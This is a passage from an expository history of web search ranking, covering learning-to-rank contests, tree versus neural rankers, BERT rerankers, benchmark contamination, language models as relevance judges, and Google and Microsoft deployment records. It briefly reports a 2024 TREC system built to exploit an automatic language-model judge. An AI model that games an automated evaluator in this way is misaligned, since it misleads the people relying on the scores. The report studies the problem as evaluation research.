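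Chapelle and Chang had expected advanced ranking algorithms to do much better than this. Their own trees predicted each document's grade, with no special method for ranking, and achieved more than four-fifths of the winner's gain over text matching. Chapelle and Chang offer two explanations for the larger gains in published papers. Some may have been due to chance on small datasets. Others may have depended on linear models, which are so limited that a clever training method helps them a lot, while trees are flexible enough to do well without one. The second explanation resembles the problem of weak baselines in ad hoc retrieval.

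They concluded that solutions to the ranking problem were "quite mature". That is true of the contest's problem, which was to make the best use of a fixed list of features. Contestants could not read the pages or collect new kinds of evidence about them. Even with these features, there was some room for improvement. Choosing the best of the top ten entries for each query would give an ERR of 0.497, about 6 per cent above the winner's. But that choice requires knowing the judgments, so part of the difference is due to luck.

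### Trees against neural networks

Once trees had won, neural networks took more than a decade to catch up on this kind of data. For much of that time, published results made it unclear how far behind they were. *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?* (Qin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that several claims of neural rankers matching or beating LambdaMART relied on comparisons with RankLib, an older implementation of it. LightGBM, a newer implementation, did far better. The table gives nDCG for the top ten results, multiplied by 100, on public data from three search engines. Its last row comes from *DenoiseRank* (Wang, Nakov and Liang, 2026), and the rest from Qin and colleagues.

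| Method | Microsoft | Yahoo! | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART in RankLib | 46.5 | 74.6 | 65.9 |
| SetRank, neural, 2020 | 47.0 | 74.5 | 68.3 |
| LambdaMART in LightGBM | 51.5 | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| Google's neural ensemble, 2021 | 53.7 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| DenoiseRank, neural, 2026 | 54.6 | 78.4 | 75.8 |

On the Istella data, LambdaMART's score differed by ten points depending on which program was used to run it, a much larger difference than the gap between SetRank and the older LambdaMART program. A reader of the SetRank results could easily have thought that neural networks had taken the lead.

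Qin and colleagues at Google trace part of the problem to features, such as click counts, that are small for most pages and very large for a few. A tree only tests whether a number is above a threshold, so the number's scale doesn't matter, but a neural network is sensitive to scale. Replacing each value x with log(1 + x) raised a plain network's score on the Istella data from 70.1 to 72.5. The team also added random noise to the training data, which made larger networks usable. In addition, they let the network compare all the documents for a query and averaged the scores of several models.

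The newest comparison doesn't give neural networks a clear win either. Wang and colleagues' model, DenoiseRank, uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It starts with random relevance scores for a query's documents and refines them step by step. DenoiseRank leads on the Microsoft data, but LambdaMART is still ahead for the top result on the other two datasets, by 75.0 to 70.0 on Istella. The comparison also omits Google's 2021 ensemble, which scored 51.89 for the top result on the Microsoft data, slightly above DenoiseRank's 51.87. An ensemble has an advantage over a single model, but scores this close five years apart hardly suggest rapid progress.

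Neural networks have a clearer advantage when judgments are scarce. *Pretrained Deep Models Outperform GBDTs in Learning-to-Rank Under Label Scarcity* found that they can beat boosted trees by first learning from documents that nobody has judged. LambdaMART remains in use because it is fast and takes little compute. *LURE-RAG* (2026) uses it to choose which documents to give a language model, and *MS-AGG* (2026) uses it as one of four models that rank candidate molecules.

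All these comparisons involve models that take a list of numbers as input. The Yahoo! dataset contains no text, so it can't be used to test transformer rerankers, which process the text of the query and the document. Scores on it could therefore stay level while a different approach to search improved.

### Why TREC scores hardly moved

The classic TREC collections had the opposite limitation, since they contained the full text but little of the other evidence that made learned ranking useful. *Discriminative Models for Information Retrieval* (Nallapati, 2004) shows the effect of this limitation. Nallapati trained a support vector machine, a standard learning method, on six features, all calculated from word counts, and compared it with a good conventional ranking formula on four TREC collections.

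He ran 16 combinations of training and test data. The learned ranker was significantly better in two, significantly worse in six and not significantly different in the other eight. He could compare both methods with the original TREC entries on two collections. The best entries there scored far higher than either method, which he attributes to query expansion. Learning to combine word counts helped little because existing formulas already combined them well.

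Nallapati then used the same method to find organisations' home pages among web documents, with the page's title and the wording of links to it as additional features. Rankers were scored by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct page. On the test queries, the conventional formula scored 0.35 using the page's text. The learned ranker scored 0.28 using only the text and 0.52 using all the features. In earlier trials, the whole improvement had come from the titles and link wording, while the number of links and the form of the page's address had added nothing.

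He trained the home-page ranker on 50 queries, so a shortage of judgments can't be the whole reason learned ranking helped so little on TREC's news collections. Fifty queries can be enough to train a simple model with 20 features, but probably not one with hundreds of trees that choose among hundreds of features. The classic TREC-8 and Robust04 collections have only 50 and 249 topics, while the Yahoo! contest had nearly 20,000 training queries.

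More judgments would not have supplied the missing features, because old newspaper articles have no incoming links and TREC's news collections came without click records. The Melbourne survey found steady improvement on only one TREC task, web topic distillation, which used government web pages and later supplied data for LETOR. This fits the explanation that the news collections lacked features rather than judgments, though the survey does not establish that learned ranking caused the improvement.

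### What clicks added

Microsoft had the data to measure what outsiders were missing. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, 2006) used 3,000 random queries from a major search engine, with human grades for about 30 results per query. The data also included eight weeks of records covering more than 12 million actions by users who had agreed to share them.

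Clicks don't reliably show which result is best. When the first relevant result was in fifth place, irrelevant results above it still got more clicks than it did. The researchers therefore compared the clicks on each result with the number expected at its position, and added features such as how long people stayed on the page.

A version of BM25 that also used titles, link wording and link counts had a MAP of 0.184. RankNet, with hundreds of features, reached 0.215, a gain of 17 per cent. Adding the behaviour features raised RankNet's MAP to 0.248, a further gain of about 15 per cent, which is close to the first.

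Adding the behaviour features to the BM25 version alone gave 0.222, slightly more than RankNet's 0.215 without them. That comparison probably overstates the value of clicks. One of the behaviour features was the result's position in the live search engine, so the BM25 version's score may have partly reflected the engine's own ranking.

Fewer than half of the test queries had any usable clicks. For those that did, adding behaviour data raised the share of searches with a relevant result at the top from 63 to 69 per cent with RankNet, and from 53 to 69 per cent with the BM25 version. The benefit came mostly from queries with poor results. Where the BM25 version's ranking was already good, the behaviour data tended to make it worse. Agichtein and colleagues thought users would probably notice the gains in the top result, but didn't test this.

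### Testing the inference about private data

These results suggest that search can improve through private data while scores on a public benchmark stay flat. The click experiment took place in the middle of the decade in which TREC scores showed no trend. It used the same queries and grades with and without the private records, so the records are the most likely cause of the difference. RankNet was also not a weak baseline, since a major search engine was already running a system that included it.

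The Yahoo! contest helps to separate the effect of private methods from that of private data. Yahoo! gave outsiders its features and relevance judgments. Hundreds of teams worked for up to three months, and the best improved on the organisers' ordinary decision trees by 1.4 per cent. Outsiders evidently had methods good enough to match a standard company method but had lacked the data. The organisers don't say whether their baseline was as good as the system Yahoo! actually used.

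But the inference is only about what can happen. Adding click data to a search engine might improve it once, and progress could then stop. One experiment from one company is not enough to estimate an annual rate of improvement, and a flat public benchmark is not in itself evidence of hidden progress.

A lack of data beyond word counts could not explain the plateau if rankers trained only on word counts had far outperformed the best TREC runs on the same newspaper articles. The click result would also be much weaker evidence for this explanation if the gain disappeared when other researchers added behaviour data to stronger rankers, as the gains from diversification disappeared on strong runs.

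The most direct test of the claim that private data brought progress during the TREC plateau would be to rerun a search company's old rankers. Engineers could run each year's ranker, with the click records available at the time, on the same pages and queries, and have people grade the results without knowing which year they came from. If the rankers from 1998 to 2008 scored about the same, the claim would be wrong for that company. The same result at all the large search companies would refute it for web search in those years.

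## Tests of a performance ceiling, and the models that passed it

Scores might have started rising again if TREC's news collections had contained click records and links. A more pessimistic explanation for the plateau was that the best formulas already did the task about as well as anyone could. Trotman and Keeler tested this in *Ad Hoc IR* (2011) by comparing BM25 with people.

### BM25 against a second assessor

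They first counted how often BM25 put at least one relevant document on the first page of ten results. It did so for at least 84 per cent of queries on two TREC collections, 88 per cent on collections of academic articles and 96 per cent on Wikipedia. This test is easy to pass, since one relevant document out of ten is enough and many topics have dozens of them.

A stricter comparison needed a human score for average precision, but nobody ranks half a million documents by hand. Trotman and Keeler got round this with topics that two assessors had judged separately:

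1. Take every document the second assessor marked relevant, and treat these documents as a results list.
2. Score the list against the first assessor's judgments.
3. The second assessor only answered yes or no, so the list has no order. Work out the score for the best order, the worst order and the average of 10,000 random orders.
4. Compare these scores with BM25's on the same topics.

Suppose the first assessor marks documents A, B and C as relevant, and the second marks A, B, D and E. We can rank the second assessor's documents and score them against the first assessor's marks. The best order starts with A and B, and its average precision is (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The worst order puts them last and scores 0.28, and the average over all orders is 0.45. A search engine that scores 0.45 therefore counts as equal to a person, although a list that began with A, B and C would score 1.

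BM25 often scored within the human range and sometimes above the human average. Trotman and Keeler concluded that "there remains very little room for improvement in ad hoc search".

Trotman and Keeler's significance tests support a weaker claim. BM25 did best relative to the second assessor on two sets of academic articles, but only five topics in one set and four in the other had been judged by two assessors. On 15 Wikipedia topics, BM25's score differed significantly from the average human score (p = 0.03) but not from the score for the worst order (p = 0.51). On the 1995 TREC collection, the human lists did much better than BM25, which they attributed to the small and biased selection of documents given to the extra assessors.

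They also pointed out that manual and automatic runs had scored about the same at TREC in 1995 and 1997. But at TREC-8 in 1999, the best manual run was far ahead of the best automatic one.

A larger problem is that the method treats disagreement between two people as the limit of the task. The second assessor in the example loses points for leaving out C, which may be just a difference of opinion. A search engine might predict the first assessor's judgments better than a colleague does. The random ordering also makes people look worse than they are, because someone who listed the documents they were surest about first would probably beat the average. Researchers can still detect progress when assessors disagree. Soboroff and Awad note that assessors differ from one another, and from themselves on another day, but that comparisons between search methods stay stable when the judgments change.

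Cummins, Lalmas and O'Riordan, in *The Limits of Retrieval Effectiveness*, came to the opposite conclusion in the same year. They kept BM25 and looked for better queries. For each topic, a program tried every word in the topic's full description, kept the one that gave the highest score, then repeatedly added the word that worked best with those already chosen. On a collection of *Financial Times* articles, the resulting queries had a MAP of 0.483, compared with 0.232 for queries that people had picked from the same text. MAP also roughly doubled on the other three collections, with queries of only four to six words.

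The program chose its words by checking the relevance judgments, so no real search engine could do the same. Some of the gain must come from fitting one assessor's quirks. Still, the experiment shows that neither the BM25 formula nor the judgments limited scores to their usual level. Much of the shortfall came from not knowing which words mattered, and knowing that depends partly on understanding the request.

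### How a language model ranks text

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, could supply some of that understanding. Google first trained it to fill in missing words in a very large amount of ordinary text, a stage known as pretraining. The model learned from this that "car" and "automobile" occur in similar contexts, without any relevance judgments. Researchers can then train it a little further on examples of queries and relevant passages.

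One way to use such a model is as a cross-encoder, which reads the query and a passage together. Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, built one as follows:

1. BM25 retrieves 1,000 passages for the query.
2. The program joins the query to one of these passages and feeds the combined text to BERT. The text can have at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. Inside the model, each word of the query can affect how the model represents each word of the passage, and the other way round.
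4. A small final layer turns the result into a probability *s* that the passage is relevant.
5. After repeating this for all 1,000 passages, the program sorts them by *s*.

As in RankNet, training reduces a cross-entropy loss, which here is −log *s* for a relevant passage and −log(1 − *s*) for an irrelevant one.

A cross-encoder has to run once for every passage, so it is too slow to use on millions of them while someone waits. A dual encoder is much faster because it processes the query and the documents separately. It turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, before any query arrives. It then turns each incoming query into a vector and looks for the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction. With vectors of length 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. If the query "car" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a page about automobiles has (0.8,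 0.6), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A page about carpets with the vector (0.96, −0.28) gets 0.35. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

To be this fast, the model must summarise each document before it receives the query. "Late interaction" models compromise by storing a vector for each token in the document and matching the query's tokens to the document's at search time.

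### The 2019 results

Nogueira and Cho tested their cross-encoder on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of about a million Bing queries. People had marked an average of one passage per query as relevant. The score for each query is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and the final score is the average multiplied by 100.

| Method | Score on the MS MARCO test queries |
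|---|---|
| BM25 | 16.5 |
| Conv-KNRM, an earlier neural ranker | 27.1 |
| Previous best entry | 28.1 |
| BERT cross-encoder | 35.8 |

A system that always ranked the relevant passage sixth would score 16.7, and one that always ranked it third would score 33.3, so a user might well notice the change from BM25.

The table also helps to separate the effects of training data and pretraining. Conv-KNRM, which was trained on MS MARCO's examples without BERT's pretraining, was already well ahead of BM25. BERT scored almost nine points higher than Conv-KNRM. After training on less than 0.3 per cent of the data, it was already 1.4 points above the previous best entry. Progress on the same benchmark then slowed. In *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* (2020), a combination of several BERT models trained with learning-to-rank methods scored 39.0 on the development queries, compared with 36.5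 for Nogueira and Cho's model.

MS MARCO was a new benchmark, so these results did not show whether scores on the old TREC collections could rise. The record on Robust04 was still the 0.3686 from 2009 that Yang and colleagues had found in their survey. Later in 2019, a team including Yang and Lin from the survey reported a higher score, 0.3697, in *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval* (Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

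News articles were a poor fit for BERT. About two-thirds of the documents in a typical result list on Robust04 exceeded its 512-token limit, and TREC's judgments apply to whole articles, so they don't identify the passages that made an article relevant. The team split each article into sentences and had BERT score each one against the query. They then combined the best few with the article's original score:

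score = a × original score + (1 − a) × (w₁ × best sentence + w₂ × second-best sentence + …)

They set the weights using Robust04's topics, always testing on held-out topics, but trained BERT itself only on other data. To their surprise, training on judgments of tweets alone gave a higher score (0.344) than training on MS MARCO alone (0.303), though MS MARCO's web passages seem closer to Robust04's news articles than tweets do. Training on MS MARCO and then on tweets gave the record.

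A margin of 0.0011 over the old record means little. The model's gains over the ranking it reordered, which came from BM25 with query expansion, are more informative. They were 27 per cent on Robust04, and 18 and 12 per cent on two newer news collections. That baseline was strong, so the objection about weak baselines doesn't apply. The result fits Yang and colleagues' earlier suggestion that TREC's own judgments were too few to teach a model to match meanings.

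Robust04 includes the 50 topics from 1997 that Trotman and Keeler had used, with much the same documents, so the Robust04 result also counts against the claimed ceiling. Lin, who had questioned the neural gains in a 2018 article, published a recantation in 2019 titled "The Neural Hype, Justified!" By the end of that year, Google was using BERT-based models in its search engine.

### Unfamiliar data

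The gains did not carry over to every kind of search. BEIR, a benchmark from 2021, gathers 18 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and scientific claims, and tests models on them without further training. In its developers' tests, cross-encoders and late-interaction models beat BM25 on average, but dual encoders trained on MS MARCO often did worse.

Dual encoders have improved a lot since then. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) compared BM25 with a dual encoder called E5 on DL19 and DL20, the test queries from TREC's deep learning track in 2019 and 2020. E5's nDCG for the top ten results was 20 points higher on DL19 and 23 higher on DL20, on a scale of 100. These tests use passages from MS MARCO, which most dual encoders have seen in training.

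BM25 can still win elsewhere. BRIGHT is a benchmark of questions that share few words with their answers, so finding a relevant document takes some reasoning. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) gives results for eight of its tasks. With web pages cut into short passages, BM25 scored 16.0 and two small dual encoders scored 14.6 and 14.0. With whole pages, BM25 scored 27.8, below the encoders' 32.8 and 28.6. A reader could cite the first result to argue that BM25, a formula from 1994, had not been overtaken, or the second to argue that it had.

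Gains from different techniques also still overlap, as they did in the surveys of older ones. On DL20, a reranker built on a language model raised BM25's nDCG by 0.197 but E5's by only 0.013. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it made E5's ranking slightly worse.

### Large language models on the old collections

BERT is small compared with the models that followed it. Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury (2026) examined whether large language models have raised scores further in *The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks*. They collected 143 publications with results on Robust04 or DL20 and tracked how the scores and baselines changed over time, much as the Melbourne survey did in 2009.

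This time scores trended upward. Recent systems that include a large language model scored 8.8 per cent higher on DL20 than the best run submitted to TREC in 2020. On Robust04, scores since 2023 have been about 20 per cent higher. The DL20 comparison is more demanding because groups at TREC in 2020 already had BERT-style models. Both gains are far smaller than the doubling Cornell's system achieved in the 1990s, but large for collections on which the best score once did not improve for ten years.

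The difficulty is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Robust04's topics and relevance judgments have been public for about two decades, so a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on them. Staudinger and colleagues adapted a detection method to reranking and found measurable contamination in both benchmarks. Scores fell when they excluded the contaminated topics, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the gains came from better methods or from memorization.

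Small test sets make this hard to settle. Suppose a new system leads by 0.06 on average, and the lead varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.15. These are invented figures, but DL20 does have only 54 topics. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about

1.96 × 0.15 / √54 = 0.04

on either side, so the lead is clearly above zero. If contamination left only 18 usable topics, the interval would extend 0.07 on either side, and the same lead could be luck.

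A lower score on the clean topics doesn't prove memorisation either, because much-discussed subjects are more likely to appear in training data and may also be easier to search for. Some of what a model retains from training would also help real users, unlike a memorised list of TREC's relevant documents. For example, a model trained on many articles about a 1990s rail strike can recognise a relevant article it has never seen.

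This uncertainty affects the gains since 2023 much more than those from 2019. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, which would not have included TREC's judgments. One of Nogueira and Cho's tests did use Wikipedia passages, so to avoid overlap they pretrained a separate BERT on only the half of Wikipedia that the test's training set used. It scored 33.5, against 15.3 for tuned BM25. The old plateau therefore ended for reasons other than contamination, even if nobody can say how much capability has risen since.

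### Language models as relevance judges

Language models increasingly make the relevance judgments too. They are much faster than human assessors, and Microsoft has reportedly used them alongside people to grade Bing's results since late 2022. But judging and ranking both require the same estimate of whether a document is relevant to a query. If the same model does both, it will naturally rate the documents it ranked highly as relevant.

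In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested how much this distorts the scores. They took BM25's top 100 passages for each query on DL19 and DL20 and reordered them with several language models. They also made an "oracle" ranking by sorting the passages according to TREC's human judgments, and made worse versions of it by swapping some good and bad results. They then calculated nDCG separately from human assessors' labels and from grades given by versions of Google's Gemini model. The table gives results for DL19.

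| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a model trained for reranking | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

Both oracle rankings scored higher than every language model when humans judged the results, but the order reversed when Gemini judged them. Balog and colleagues interpret this as a clear bias in favour of rankers built on language models.

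The bias may be smaller than the reversal suggests. The oracle ranking is perfect only by the labels that produced it, so any independent judge, including a second human assessor, would probably score it lower. Trotman and Keeler's human lists lost points in the same way. The Gemini ranker's lead over BM25 is also nearly the same on both sets of labels, at 0.241 on the human labels and 0.235 on the model's. A researcher who used only the model's labels would have measured that gain about correctly, although the model's generous grades leave less room at the top of the scale. A second set of human judgments on the same rankings would show how much of the reversal is bias.

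Telling good systems apart is harder for a model. On DL19, human judgments showed a clear difference between RankT5 and another reranker, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments showed no significant difference. Gemini's judgments also showed a significant difference between two systems that the human judgments did not separate. Comparisons between good systems matter most for measuring current progress, since most new methods improve only slightly on the previous ones.

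Systems can also be designed to exploit an automatic judge. Balog and colleagues cite one such system entered in a 2024 TREC track. It ranked 5th under automatic judging and 28th under human judging. Even without such intent, a judge may miss a system's errors if it shares the biases that caused them. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports that when researchers added invented publication dates to passages, all seven models tested moved those with newer dates up the rankings, though larger models did so less.

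Balog and colleagues had one Gemini model rewrite the passages in the oracle ranking and another judge the result. The score hardly changed, from 0.883 for the original text to 0.868 for the rewritten text, so they did not find that the judge preferred text written by a language model.

### Benchmarks with room left

Strong systems now get such similar scores on MS MARCO, BEIR and even BRIGHT that the benchmarks barely separate them. In 2011, Trotman and Keeler saw that scores had stopped rising and concluded that the task was nearly finished. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) argue that the present levelling off comes from the benchmarks themselves.

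The test compares two scores for each benchmark. One is the best nDCG that any practical search system achieves. The other is the nDCG that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 achieves when it reorders a pool of roughly 300 documents per query, to which the researchers have added every known relevant document. If the scores are close, search systems already find most of what a strong model can recognise. The scores were close on several existing benchmarks and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions for AI agents that search repeatedly, which uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web.

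The researchers then built five tasks in which relevance depends on something left unstated in the document. In one, the search system must find tweets that imply a certain opinion about a war without expressing it. In another, it must find a passage from a US Congress hearing from a vague description of the exchange, with no names or dates. The table gives nDCG for the top ten results. The agent uses GPT-5.2 to plan four rounds of searches and read the results.

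| Task | BM25 | Best dual encoder | Search agent | GPT-5.2 with relevant documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with an implied opinion | 0.002 | 0.135 | 0.226 | 0.478 |
| Chats in which an AI model fails in a given way | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.435 |
| Maths problems with the same proof technique | 0.034 | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.317 |
| Texts by the same author on other subjects | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.061 | 0.515 |
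| Half-remembered congressional exchange | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0.913 |

OpenAI models also helped write the queries and decide which documents were relevant in the first three tasks, so GPT-5.2's scores there may be inflated. The last two tasks don't have this problem, because one relies on recorded authorship and each congressional query in the other started from a known passage. These two tasks also show the largest gaps, so biased judging is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

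Rephrasing a request several times helps the agent find a hearing that someone half remembers. But it worsens the results when the task is to match an author's style, probably because the rewritten queries keep the subject and lose the style.

How good search technology is at these tasks depends on how much can be spent on each search. GPT-5.2 can recognise the right congressional passage when shown it, but there are 213,650 passages, and having the model read them all for every query would be far too expensive for a public search engine. The engine's users would see a failed search even though a model capable of recognising the answer was already on sale.

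The gap has begun to close. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), published four months after the benchmark, describes a dual encoder with 3 billion parameters that beat the best earlier practical systems on the four tasks its developers tried. They trained it on artificial queries similar to the benchmark's, without using the benchmark's relevance judgments or calling a larger model. It still scored lower than GPT-5.2 did when supplied with the relevant documents, mainly because its first search missed many of them.

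Newer benchmarks can also reduce the risk of contamination by using material from after a model's training data ends. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests how well systems find earlier papers that might inspire a given research project, and part of the test uses such material. Rerankers built on models with better general reasoning mostly did better, while weaker models added little and sometimes made the original ranking worse. This newer part has only 46 main questions, so small differences between systems on it will be as hard to interpret as those on DL20.

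## Company records of what was deployed and when

We can date the main advances in ranking fairly well from public tests. Microsoft researchers published RankNet in 2005, and in 2019 rerankers built on BERT beat the best earlier scores on both new and old test collections. To see how closely products follow such advances, we also need to know when search engines began to use them. The evidence for this comes from blog posts, press interviews and the antitrust case that the US government brought against Google in 2020, which put some of the company's emails, slides and interview notes on the public record.

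### The learned ranker that Google did not use

In 2008 Google ranked pages with a hand-tuned formula that combined about 200 signals, which are pieces of evidence about a page or a query, such as the number of links to the page. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, told Anand Rajaraman, who wrote the blog Datawocky, that the company also had a learned model. The best version was as good as the hand-tuned formula, and sometimes better, on Google's own measures of result quality, but Google had not switched to it. *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) quotes Rajaraman's report of the conversation.

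Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, because the experts who had built the formula believed they could do better than a learned model. The other was the fear that the model would make catastrophic errors on searches very unlike its training data, which the search team thought was less likely with its formula. According to KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), Google ran the learned model in parallel with the formula and got very similar results from both.

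Good average scores could not have removed that fear, because a test set can easily miss rare failures. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* reports that Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, gave 15,000 queries as an example of a test set's size at the antitrust trial in 2023. If a model gave absurd results for one query in 100,000, a set of that size would have only a 14 per cent chance of containing even one such query, but a billion searches would produce 10,000 of them. A hand-tuned formula can fail too, but the engineers who wrote it have a better chance of finding the cause.

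Norvig's statement is the clearest evidence that Google held back a working technique, though it is secondhand and Rajaraman gave no scores. A model that roughly matched the formula would also have changed little for users, so Google delayed adopting the method but did not necessarily withhold a large gain in quality.

### Microsoft's switch in 2005

At Microsoft, a neural ranker reached users almost at once. The company's researchers and its web search team began working together on ranking in 2004. In June 2005 Ken Moss, the general manager of MSN Search, Bing's predecessor, announced "a brand new ranker" based on a neural net (quoted in glinden, 2005, *MSN Search and Learning to Rank*). The ranker was RankNet, and in a 2015 Microsoft retrospective, also titled *RankNet*, Burges counts three generations of ranking algorithms from the collaboration, ending with the boosted decision trees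 that Bing was using by 2015.

Microsoft had less to give up than Google because its previous ranker was already a learned model, though it could only compute weighted sums of features and took several days to train on a cluster of computers. Burges recalls in *Machine Learning for Industry* that RankNet trained in about an hour on one machine. Microsoft's other accounts put it at a couple of hours and one day, so these recollections are approximate. He considers the speed as important as the accuracy because it lets a team test many more ideas. Glinden remarked in 2005 that machine learning was already common in web ranking and that only the neural network was unusual, which would make Google's hand-tuned formula the exception.

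Early adoption did not make people prefer Microsoft's search engine. In its ruling against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) found that Google already had about 80 per cent of US searches on Windows computers when it launched its Chrome browser. The judge thought Google's high quality and brand had probably weakened the effect of the default search engine on those computers. Market share reflects habit and reputation as well as quality, so it is only indirect evidence of what people thought of the results.

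Slides that the Department of Justice (2023) presented at the trial address quality directly, but for a later period. The government's expert argued that Google's measurements overstated its lead over Bing, partly because Google trained its rankers on the same kind of ratings that it used for the comparison. The expert did not claim that Bing was better.

User data may explain Google's lead in 2008, though someone comparing the two engines then could easily have credited a more advanced ranking method. Google's Navboost system, which Nayak dated to 2005 or earlier, counts which results people click for each query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) reports that Eric Lehman, who worked on ranking at Google for about 17 years, called it "just a big table" and not machine learning. A Google engineer wrote in an email that Navboost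 alone was probably worth more than the rest of ranking, at least as measured by clicks. The court found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years. With that much more data, an engine with a simpler method could stay ahead, though the ratio comes from recent years.

### RankBrain and the change of leadership

RankBrain is the first deep-learning system that Google is known to have used in ranking. It turns words into vectors to estimate whether an unfamiliar phrase means much the same as a familiar one. *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (Clark, 2015) reports that a team that began with about five engineers spent a year on it, and that Amit Singhal, the head of search, approved its full release in early 2015. An article by the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in *(Off Topic) Machine learning and the ordering of Google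 search results* (O'Toole, 2016), puts the launch in April.

Google first described RankBrain publicly in October, when its research scientist Greg Corrado told Clark about it. Corrado said that RankBrain was already the third most important of Google's hundreds of signals, and that turning it off would harm users as much as forgetting to serve half of Wikipedia's pages. These are a company's claims about its own work, but if they are even roughly right, search improved substantially about half a year before Google announced the change, while the results page still showed a list of links.

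Clark also reports a test in which Google's search engineers looked at some pages and guessed which one Google's search engine would rank first. They were right 70 per cent of the time, and RankBrain was right 80 per cent. The test measured how well each could predict the existing engine's choice, so an engineer who picked a better page than the engine did was marked wrong. The result shows that a learned system could imitate the engine closely, but gives little evidence about whether it could improve on it. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* nevertheless took the result to mean that RankBrain was better than people at ranking pages.

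At first, Google used RankBrain mainly for the 15 per cent of each day's queries that the company had never seen before. Norvig had said in 2008 that the search team feared a learned model would fail on queries of this kind. But RankBrain was one signal among hundreds, so the other signals could limit the damage when it was wrong, whereas the model Norvig described would have replaced the whole formula.

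Edmond Lau, a former member of the search team, wrote that Singhal had a philosophical bias against machine learning because it was hard to explain why a learned system ranked one result above another and hard to adjust it directly. Other former employees agreed, according to Metz (2016) in *AI Is Transforming Google Search. The Rest of the Web Is Next*. One, who asked not to be named, said that Google's advertising team had taken up neural networks while the search team was still reluctant. Metz also reports that Singhal announced his retirement on 3 February 2016 and that Google replaced him with John Giannandrea, who oversaw its work on artificial intelligence.

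Google expanded its use of RankBrain around the same time, from less than 15 per cent of queries in 2015 to every query by June 2016, according to Search Engine Land's *Google uses RankBrain for every search, impacts rankings of "lots" of them*. The new head of search may not explain the expansion, since Singhal had approved the system and Google may have begun to extend it before he left. Caution about machine learning also continued after his departure. In March 2017, Google's Gary Illyes said he did not expect machine learning to take over most of the ranking algorithms, because it was too hard to debug (Search Engine Roundtable, 2017).

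### BERT inside Google

BERT reached search much faster. Google released the model in 2018 and was using it in search by the end of 2019. On 26 December 2018, weeks after the release, the Google engineer Lehman emailed colleagues that a deep-learning system would soon "clearly outperform" the relevance algorithms that Google had accumulated over 20 years. He was nearly certain that this would happen within five years and thought it possible within six months. A colleague replied that six months was much closer than five years (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2019).

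Lehman had just seen BERT abruptly overtake almost everything built by the team that extracts direct answers from web pages, which he said came as a complete shock. He limited his prediction to relevance, meaning whether a page and a query are about the same thing, and thought machine learning was much less suited to other parts of ranking. He also warned that another company might do this first. BERT had shown that learning from raw text could replace much of what Google learned from its users' behaviour, and so remove some of its advantage over competitors.

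The emails mention both practical and human reasons for going slowly. The engineers wanted to be able to make narrow changes with predictable effects, anticipate errors, and avoid relying too heavily on metrics. One engineer asked why they preferred their own "artisanal" ranking to a system that learns the whole task, like the one Google's advertising side had. Lehman also asked how to discuss this with the people who worked on web ranking "without crushing morale". Another engineer recalled that people outside the Navboost team had once resented it for "stealing wins".

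Cost was a further obstacle. Google's *Bullet-points for presentation to Sundar*, an undated briefing for chief executive Sundar Pichai that became public in 2023, reports "very significant improvements" from early experiments with BERT in web ranking and other areas. It adds that serving BERT to users would take "multiple orders of magnitude" more hardware. People who write such a briefing are usually asking for money, so they have a reason to stress both the benefit and the need. But Nayak also testified that cost limits the use of RankBrain, which adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results because running it on hundreds would be too expensive.

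### Signals that engineers can repair

By 2025 Google had used deep learning in ranking for ten years, but most of its signals still came from other methods. In the Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim, who had worked on Navboost for many years, said that almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank (Google's name for BERT when used in ranking) was "hand-crafted". Google built the signals this way so that engineers could find out what had gone wrong and fix it.

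Kim described the method in some detail. Engineers look at data for a signal, choose a curve that converts the raw number into a score, and set the point at which the score should rise. One common choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m) / s))

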